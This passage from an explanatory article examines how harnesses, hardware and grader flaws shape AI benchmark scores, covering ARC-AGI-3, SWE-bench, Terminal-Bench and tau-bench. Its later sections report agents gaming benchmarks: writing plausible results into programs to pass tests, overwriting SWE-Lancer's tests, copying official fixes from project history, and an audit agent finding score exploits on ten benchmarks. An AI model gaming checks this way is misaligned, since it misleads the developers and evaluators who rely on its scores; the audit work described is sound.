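| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

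The 62.7% and 99.9% figures are the best scores on the Standard harness and the adapter respectively, and they come from different rows of the results table. The model scored 36 points higher with the adapter when both runs used maximum effort, and 80 points higher when both used low effort. Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the adapter, where the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. Because the effect of the harness depends on the effort setting and vice versa, a score should be reported with both.

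Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. With reasoning off, the model probably works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, it probably does some of that work in private reasoning, which is then lost.

The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning does not fully explain the adapter's gains. If Astra really did no private reasoning there, the adapter had none to preserve, so the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from how it handled the rest of the conversation.

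In the cases that both harnesses solved, the higher-scoring adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third as long. Astra's 99.9% result cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

At maximum effort on the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines learned to finish the games. It called the result a major milestone, and added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

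### How 99.9% came to stand next to 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but didn't mention a harness in that sentence. The previous OpenAI model on the list, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%, so anyone comparing the two scores would see a rise of 92 points in two months.

Astra's 99.9% came from the adapter, while Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this comparison "ran widely" and acknowledges that TNW also published it without the caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which reduces the gap from 92 points to 55.

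The mistake was avoidable, because ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores on launch day. Some writers used them properly. The programmer Simon Willison gave both scores and named the harness used for each. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) put the lower score first.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. In July, Sol had already scored 38.3% on the easier public games with retained reasoning and compaction. Astra scored 99.9% on the harder games with similar settings. The harness alone can't explain a gap of more than 60 points, so most of the progress with these settings came from the newer model. People who compared 99.9% with 7.8% exaggerated the improvement, but they were right that Astra was the better model.

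OpenAI could also choose which adapter result to publish. According to TNW, a draft the company sent to journalists under embargo gave 98.6%. That is the adapter score at maximum effort, while 99.9% is the score at high effort. If OpenAI did replace the first score with the second, it picked the best of six runs, though the 1.3-point gain is tiny compared with the effect of the harness.

The official record can lead to the same mistake. ARC Prize's *Results* lists all scores on the benchmark in one column, where GPT-5.6 has 7.78%, Claude Opus 5 has 30.16% and GPT-6 has 99.95%. The column switches from one harness to the other somewhere between July and September. The scores on the Standard harness aren't fully comparable over time either. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization rewrote the prompt around the start of June to explicitly invite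 models to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of the rise from the spring's scores of under 1% may be due to the new prompt.

### Two columns, two leaders

By December 2026 several models had scores on both harnesses. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapter, the first perfect score, and 70.3% on the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness, with 79% according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and 81.2% according to Faisal's later article. ARC Prize's list of results gives Fable 97.7%, which must be its adapter score.

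| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads in one column and Astra in the other, so Anthropic and OpenAI could each advertise the best model on ARC-AGI-3 and cite a genuine score from the organization that runs the test. A score reported without its test setup misleads even a reader who only wants to know which of the two systems did better.

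Unlike the kidney-stone reversal, this one has nothing to do with the task mix, because all three models played the same games.

Astra's lead on the adapter is less informative than its lead on the Standard harness, because all three models score close to the ceiling on the adapter. Its 2.3-point lead over Fable there equals little more than one game out of 55. Gemini is more than 20 points behind Astra on the Standard harness but almost level with Fable on the adapter. The adapter scores show that all three models can play these games very well when they keep their memory, but they are little help in judging which is best.

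### A generic harness or production settings

ARC Prize had good reasons to want a plain harness. In early tests, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A score from such a harness partly measures how well its human designers understood the games. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public set with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it with a stronger model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result. To show how little a public-set score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recordings of human players.

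The settings OpenAI switched on are different because they contain nothing about puzzle games. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A harness that deletes this reasoning tests the model under conditions that it wasn't trained for and that users of those products don't encounter. It also makes the comparison with people strange, since the testers in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

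François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but called general settings fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to every API user. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. After Astra's release, ARC Prize committed to publishing both scores.

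OpenAI has an interest in the method that gives it higher scores, but whether its argument is right doesn't depend on its motives. ARC Prize's own runs in September confirmed that the settings make a large difference to the score.

A generic interface can also suit one model better than another, even when it is identical for every model. Moving from the Standard harness to the adapter added 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, about 17 for Fable and 48 for Gemini. These gains differ partly because a model that starts lower has more room to rise before it reaches 100%. The scores don't show why Fable does so well on the Standard harness. It may be better at deciding what to write down, which is a useful ability, or the format may happen to fit the way Anthropic trains its models.

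The Standard score measures how well a model does when it gets the same bare interface as other models and has to choose what to remember. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, so this is the right score for its purposes. The adapter score shows developers how well the model does with the memory features its maker supplies, which is closer to what they will actually use. But comparing two companies' adapter scores means comparing each model together with its maker's way of handling long conversations.

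ARC Prize tried a third setup, in which Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find paths, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrols. ARC Prize describes such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

Neither official harness can show whether a model practiced on similar games during training. Suspicion of such practice arose in July, when Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model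 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

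## Coding agents: how much of a score belongs to the model

On ARC-AGI-3, a change of harness moved one model's score by 36 points. That benchmark uses puzzle games, which are an unusual test. Many more people buy AI models for coding than for playing games, and the companies that sell coding agents build their own harnesses.

From 2024 to early 2026, developers usually compared coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python programs. The agent gets a program and a bug report, edits the code and submits its change as a patch. Automatic tests then grade the patch, which must pass new tests that check the repair and must not break anything that worked before.

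Most of the tasks are short. In a representative sample of 100, 39 tasks would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 52 between 15 minutes and an hour, 8 between one and four hours, and 1 more than four hours. An agent could score 80% by solving 88% of the tasks that take under an hour and none of the longer ones.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some tests reject correct patches, and models have increasingly seen the problems and their solutions in training. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests. If those tests rejected every correct patch, a perfect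 programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best model.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. According to OpenAI, scores on it also rose, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may be due to better harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

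### Three models in three harnesses

Those two Opus scores come from a paper published in May 2026. Its authors, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on the 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. Each model worked in three harnesses:

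- The minimal harness shows the model all its earlier steps in order, along with long descriptions of every tool. It doesn't retry when a tool fails, and it doesn't check the model's work.
- The improved harness summarizes older steps and retrieves the five most relevant ones. It offers only the tools that suit the task and makes up to three attempts when a tool fails.
- The full harness adds a self-check after every step, detects repeated loops and contradictions, and can return the agent to an earlier state.

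Each combination of model and harness attempted all 100 tasks twice, with at most 50 steps per task. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs:

| | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal harness | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved harness | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full harness | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

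The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GPT-5.4, for example, averages 59.0 over the three harnesses, so its variance is (4.0² + 0.5² + 4.5²)/3 = 12.17. The three variances across harnesses (bottom row) average 18.48, and the three across models (right-hand column) average 2.37, so by this measure the harness mattered 7.8 times as much as the model. Squaring exaggerates the contrast, and the square root of 7.8 is 2.8. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

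Both averages include the effect of particular models doing better in particular harnesses. With that effect counted separately, the harness accounts for 16.7 of the total variance of 19.0 (88%), the model for 0.6 (3%), and the combination of the two for 1.8 (9%).

The percentages divide up the differences among these nine scores, so they depend on which models and harnesses are in the table. The 3% is not the model's share of any one score, since a harness without a model would solve nothing.

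The agents' logs show possible reasons why the harness made a difference. In the minimal harness, a model often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of what it had learned, or broke something else. The improved harness kept the model's work more narrowly focused, and the full harness caught failed edits and useless test commands before the model submitted its patch. Model fees rose only slightly, from about $71 with the minimal harness to about $78 with the full one, and GPT-5.4 cost less to run in the full harness.

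### Six reversals out of nine

Each harness produced a different winner. GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal harness, Kimi in the improved one and GLM in the full one.

| Pair of models | Minimal | Improved | Full | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 | GPT by 2.5 | GPT by 2.0 | GLM by 2.0 | 2 of 3 |
| GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 | GLM by 0.5 | Kimi by 2.5 | GLM by 5.0 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 | GPT by 3.0 | Kimi by 0.5 | GPT by 3.0 | 2 of 3 |

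A reversal means that two models swap order between two harnesses. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, and six of them are reversals. Six is the maximum, because each pair of models can swap order in at most two of the three pairs of harnesses.

The six reversals are weak evidence that different models suit different harnesses, because the table is about what one would expect by chance from three equally good models. Three of the reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is a single task in one of the two runs. The first run alone has three reversals, because some of the models tied. If the order of the models in each harness were random, all six reversals would still appear 47% of the time.

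### How much the design decided the result

Zhang and colleagues chose these three models because they had almost the same scores on a public coding leaderboard, between 44.6 and 45.4. The variance across models was therefore bound to be small. If two models had equal scores and the third scored nine points lower in every harness, the variance across models would match the 18.48 for harnesses. With a 20-point gap, it would be almost five times the variance for harnesses. They restrict their claim to models of comparable ability and don't present the ratio of 7.8 as universal.

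The minimal harness was also deliberately poor. From the improved harness to the full one, scores rose by 9 points for GLM, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi, an average of about 5. That is much closer to the spread between models, which was 2.5 points in one of these harnesses and 5 in the other. For a developer, the choice between two good harnesses therefore matters less than the headline ratio suggests.

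Sampling error is another problem. If two combinations get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the gap between their scores has a 95% margin of error of almost 9 points. Every gap between models in the table is smaller than that. GLM's 13-point gain from the minimal to the full harness is larger, and the 8.5-point gains of the other two models are borderline. A second run on the same 100 tasks can't show how the results would differ on other tasks.

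The two runs also agree surprisingly well, with no combination's score changing by more than one point. If even ten of the 100 tasks had had different results in the second run, the totals would typically have differed by two or three points. Agents can take many different paths in 50 steps, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

The claim is about long tasks, but 91 of these 100 would take a person less than an hour. The harness might matter more on longer tasks, where an agent has more to remember and more mistakes to recover from, but nine long tasks are too few to tell.

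All three models in the experiment still improved with each better harness, by an average of 10 points from the minimal to the full one. That gain is large enough to outweigh the differences between models of similar ability, but it isn't evidence that the choice of model hardly matters.

Zhang and colleagues also cite public leaderboards, where the effects are sometimes larger but harder to interpret. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent harness and 72% to 75% in a harness from its maker, xAI. They also report that adding a search tool raised various models' scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of two of them, but this example is weaker than it looks. If both models got the tool, such similar gains could reverse their order only if they were almost exactly tied. If only one got it, the reversal shows that the tool helps, but not that it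 suits one model better.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. Before then, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness.

Some of the comparisons set a harness built for one benchmark against a generalist one. The specialized harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues quote results from this leaderboard in which GPT-5's score for repairing software fell from 46% to 12% when it moved to the generalist harness.

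There is also better evidence here that some models suit some harnesses. On a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, though their scores differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues give this as an example of how a harness can affect costs, but the models also differed, so the harness may not explain the whole ninefold difference.

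The paper also compares higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, more effort brought no improvement. The abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about half the comparisons would still show no improvement. The "high" setting for Claude models also allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer reasoning of newer models.

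Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs, checked a sample of its findings by hand, and found problems that a score can't show. In eight cases, agents doing a web-research benchmark found the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to get past the tests. One customer-service harness contained examples from the benchmark, so the team discarded the results from that harness after it had paid for the runs.

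Other problems made agents look worse than they were. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of their failed tasks. On the web-research benchmark, the task instructions required a blank answer if agents found nothing, but the harness instructions required them to mark this differently. Some agents wrote an explanation instead and lost points.

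Even a model's name doesn't fully identify what the testers ran. Some providers replaced a model without notice and kept the same name. Services that resell access to models could supply versions compressed to different degrees under one name.

### When more memory makes the test easier

Even with the same model, harness and tasks, scores can depend on the computer used. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on jobs done through a computer's command line, such as building software or fitting a statistical model. It recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports what happened when the company varied those amounts.

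Anthropic had noticed that its own scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Its system treated the recommended amount as a strict maximum and shut down any task that exceeded it, even for a moment. The official leaderboard tolerated brief excesses. Anthropic then ran one Claude model under six settings, from strict limits to none:

| Resources allowed | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
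|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about +2 points, within noise |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | +6 points |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. They hardly raised the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway.

Above that level, the test became easier. Errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every task saved from an error had succeeded, more than 2 points of the rise would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rise to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing the usual Python packages. Under strict limits, this exhausts the memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write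 the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory, so the limit affects which model looks better.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised scores there by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads under 3 points until they know that the settings match. That is sensible for moderate differences in hardware, but scores in Anthropic's own tests differed by 6 points between the most extreme hardware settings.

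The advice for test designers has had some effect. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0 and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

### The case that rankings survive

People mostly consult a leaderboard to learn which system is better. If a harder test or a worse computer lowers every score by ten points, the order stays the same and readers can still tell which system is better. Good historical evidence for this defense of leaderboards comes from ImageNet, the picture benchmark that started the deep-learning boom.

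*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new ImageNet test of 10,000 pictures, built by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The models' ranking hardly changed, however. AlexNet was 64th on both tests. The model ranked first on the old test came third on the new one, and the model ranked fourth came first.

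A model's accuracy on the new test was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points, so a lead on the old test became slightly larger on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of competition had tuned models to the particular pictures in the old test, because in that case the newest models would have lost the most accuracy.

Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. From the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, they built three versions of the test that differed in how readily human workers had recognized the objects. Average accuracy was 14 points lower on the hardest version than on the easiest, which showed that small changes in selection could have a large effect. But people recognized the pictures in the hardest version about as readily as the original ones (73% against 71%), and accuracy was still 12 points lower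 than on the originals, so the difference must come from something this measure missed.

They also offer a simple mathematical illustration of how the order could survive. Suppose each model has a single level of skill, s, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

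where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every model's accuracy. But μ and σ are the same for every model, so the one with the higher s always comes out ahead.

This argument depends on every model taking the same test. The best model scored 72.2% on the new pictures, and an older network, VGG-19, scored 74.2% on the old ones, so comparing scores across the two tests would wrongly rank VGG-19 higher. The argument also assumes that a single number can describe a model's skill. That assumption fails for agents C and A in the hypothetical example, because one is better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones. It can also fail when a harness raises one model's effective skill more than another's.

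### Giving every model the same preparation

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the benchmark researcher Moritz Hardt calls rankings, rather than scores, "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". One of his examples is ImageNot, a set of messy web pictures that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

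But Hardt doesn't think this stability carries over automatically to language models. The ImageNet designs all learned from the same training pictures, while each language model learns from text its developer chose. Some of that text may closely resemble the test, so a worse model can win because it "crammed better". Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that this might explain why some model families appear superior. To correct for it, they propose training every model briefly on the same relevant examples before the test.

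Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the extra training and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

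The extra training seems to have revealed differences that already existed between the models, rather than simply making them more alike. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, those that better predicted ordinary text before the extra training tended to rank higher after it, with an average τ of 0.78.

This supports the defense of rankings, but only after the testers correct for a difference in preparation. The corrected ranking shows which model would be best after further training, so someone who wants to use a model as it is needs the uncorrected one. No one in this work has shown that the method helps with coding agents. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice. The method is also hard to apply because many companies don't let outsiders train their models freely, and many benchmarks have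 no training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a method that needs no separate training examples and that made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree more closely.

### When a ranking can be trusted without the details

Without such a correction, even tests of the same skill can rank models very differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test how well models rate software vulnerabilities and identify attackers. Across the same ten models, the rank correlation τ between the benchmarks was only 0.29 for the first skill and 0.24 for the second, which means they ordered more than a third of the pairs of models differently. The benchmarks had different rules for extracting and scoring answers, but their questions may have differed too.

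*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gives a cleaner example, because it compares two sets of results on the same benchmarks. Its model rankings mostly agreed with those of HELM, an established collection of test results, on ten benchmarks (an average correlation of 0.74). On four others, where a model had to type an answer in exactly the right form, the correlation was only 0.25. The models saw worked examples first in HELM but not in the new test. Only three models were in both sets, so these figures could change a great deal if two models swapped places in one ranking.

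A ranking is more reliable when the scores are far apart. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that a small sample of a benchmark's questions is more likely to rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark when the models are further apart in performance. The nine SWE-bench scores show the same pattern. The model averages are only about one point apart, and the order of the models changed from one harness to another. The harnesses, whose averages are about five points apart, kept the same order for every model: full, improved, minimal.

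A ranking is therefore reliable when the lead is larger than anything the undisclosed conditions could plausibly have added, or when those conditions affect every system about equally, as the new ImageNet pictures did. For coding agents, hardware can add up to 6 points, and a better harness can add about 10 and occasionally more than 30. A 40-point lead on SWE-bench would usually identify the better model even if the developers used different harnesses. But on SWE-bench Pro, Zhang and colleagues found the six leading models within 4.9 points of one another in a single standard harness, so their order would have been unreliable if each developer had used its own.

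A tester can avoid much of this problem by running every model the same way. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, does this for SWE-bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The resulting ranking is fair for that setup but may not hold in another, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a single shared harness but want testers to disclose its settings on a standard form called a Harness Card. They also accept running at least two models in at least two harnesses and publishing all the scores. Their experiment, which produced nine scores, cost about $216 in model fees.

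## Customer-service agents: passing by doing nothing, and passing once

A coding agent that submits no patch scores zero on SWE-bench, because the bug is still there. But on τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark for customer-service agents, a program that did nothing scored 38% on one set of tasks. An agent running GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, scored 35% on the same set.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes two invented businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a customer database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, check it against the policy and make the right changes.

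In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she can't do both. Her instructions are to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much each would save. A successful agent returns the bottle and mentions both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

After the conversation, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and checks the agent's messages for any required information. This works well when the task calls for a change to the database. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) corrupted one database change in the record of a successful conversation, and the grade fell from 1 to 0.

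### Where the 38% comes from

Some of the customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the original one. But an agent that sends only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, and the grader can't tell its silence from a refusal. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop's. The do-nothing agent passes all of them and nothing else, so its airline score is

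0.38 × 100% + 0.62 × 0% = 38%.

An agent that does nothing scores at most 6% on the shop's tasks, while GPT-4o scored 61.2%. The flaw hardly affects scores on these tasks but makes scores on the other half of the benchmark unreliable, because the two halves have different mixes of tasks.

GPT-4o's airline score of 35.2% is hard to interpret without knowing that mix, because very different agents could get the same score. GPT-4o could have passed 93% of the tasks that called for a refusal and none of the others, or it could have failed every refusal and passed 57% of the tasks that called for a change. A reader needs the share of refusal tasks and a separate success rate for each kind. If the developer publishes neither, the do-nothing agent's score at least shows that the baseline is above zero.

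The refusal tasks are still a useful test of agents that try to help. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its score fell by 22 points to 10.8%. At that score, it must have failed at least 70% of the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, presumably because it granted requests it should have refused. A grader that also required the agent to explain the refusal would keep these tasks useful and fail an agent that does nothing.

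*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier reviewers had found other errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in the other 24. Models scored much higher on the 26 tasks it kept. These errors mostly made agents look worse than they were, whereas the do-nothing flaw could make them look better.

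### Other benchmarks that agents can pass without doing the work

Zhu and colleagues turned their experience into a checklist and applied it to ten agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, and seven had flaws in how they judged the results. The size and direction of the error varied a lot:

- SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.
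- KernelBench asks for fast programs for graphics chips. It checked them on random numbers but always in the same arrangement, so programs that would fail on other arrangements still passed. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points.
- CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. One check looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, even though the command could appear there without having run. Fixing the benchmark cut the overestimate by about 33 points.
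- OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites that later changed. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section and understated one agent's performance there by 28 points.

A reader can't correct for such errors with a general discount, because OSWorld's score was too low and the other three were too high.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search for these flaws. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, they set a coding agent to look for ways of getting a high score without doing the tasks, using only what a model could see and do in a normal run. The agent found a way on all ten benchmarks it examined, with nearly perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The most common serious weakness was that the grader relied on something the agent could change.

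Some of the benchmarks were much easier to repair than others. On four of them, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two of these the tool eventually found no vulnerabilities, though some may remain. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after a first round of patches, because their designs let the agent interfere with the grading, which a small patch couldn't fix.

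A harness can also do so much of the work that the model hardly matters. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable online service. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. The grader also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. Once the models had to do these jobs themselves and the grader compared their records with the true ones, eight models' average scores ranged from 0 to 97.4%.

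### The test, the agent and the developer

These audits show that a model can score high without the ability being tested, but that doesn't mean any published score was false. For example, nothing suggests that GPT-4o was exploiting τ-bench. It attempted the customers' requests and handled them poorly.

Wang and colleagues mention that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by searching the project's recorded history and copying the official repair. Its published score was 81.4%, and without those answers it would have been about 61%. The model might have solved some of those tasks without copying, so its real ability was probably somewhere between the two figures.

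The agent copied answers that the benchmark had left accessible, and the developer reported the total. Benchmark designers can prevent this by removing the later history, and developers can catch it by reading the agent's logs before publishing. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether a developer skipped the logs and reported an inflated score in good faith, or knew about the copying and gamed the benchmark by reporting the score anyway.

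### At least once, or every time

Even with a sound test, an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Two metrics describe this, and their names are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k ("pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. For a task that the agent passes with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

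and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With a single attempt, both are simply the success rate.

Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then look at every possible group of k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent passes a task in three of five runs. The five runs form ten pairs. Three of those pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 90%. One agent with a 60% success rate can therefore truthfully advertise 30%, 60% or 90%.

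Pass@k suits work where someone can check the attempts and throw away the bad ones, such as writing a program that has good tests. A customer-service agent can't throw away an attempt after giving a customer the wrong refund. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for that kind of work, which measures how often all k attempts at a task succeed. They found that GPT-4o passed about 60% of the shop's tasks on one attempt, but fewer than 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts.

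That sounds terrible, but if every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, the result would have been 0.6^8, or about 1.7%. The successes must have been concentrated in the easier tasks. In terms of the task mix,

pass^k = Σ w_d · p_d^k,

so tasks that the agent nearly always passes dominate the score as k grows. If GPT-4o always passed 24% of the tasks and had a 47% chance on each of the others, it would score 60% on one attempt and 24% on all of eight. Other mixtures fit as well, but all of them include a good number of tasks that it could do dependably.

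Newer results show the same pattern. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and insurance. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives five-run results for Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks, and *LOGIGEN* (2026) gives four-run results for a research model on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The last column shows what each model would have scored on all attempts if every task had been equally hard for it:

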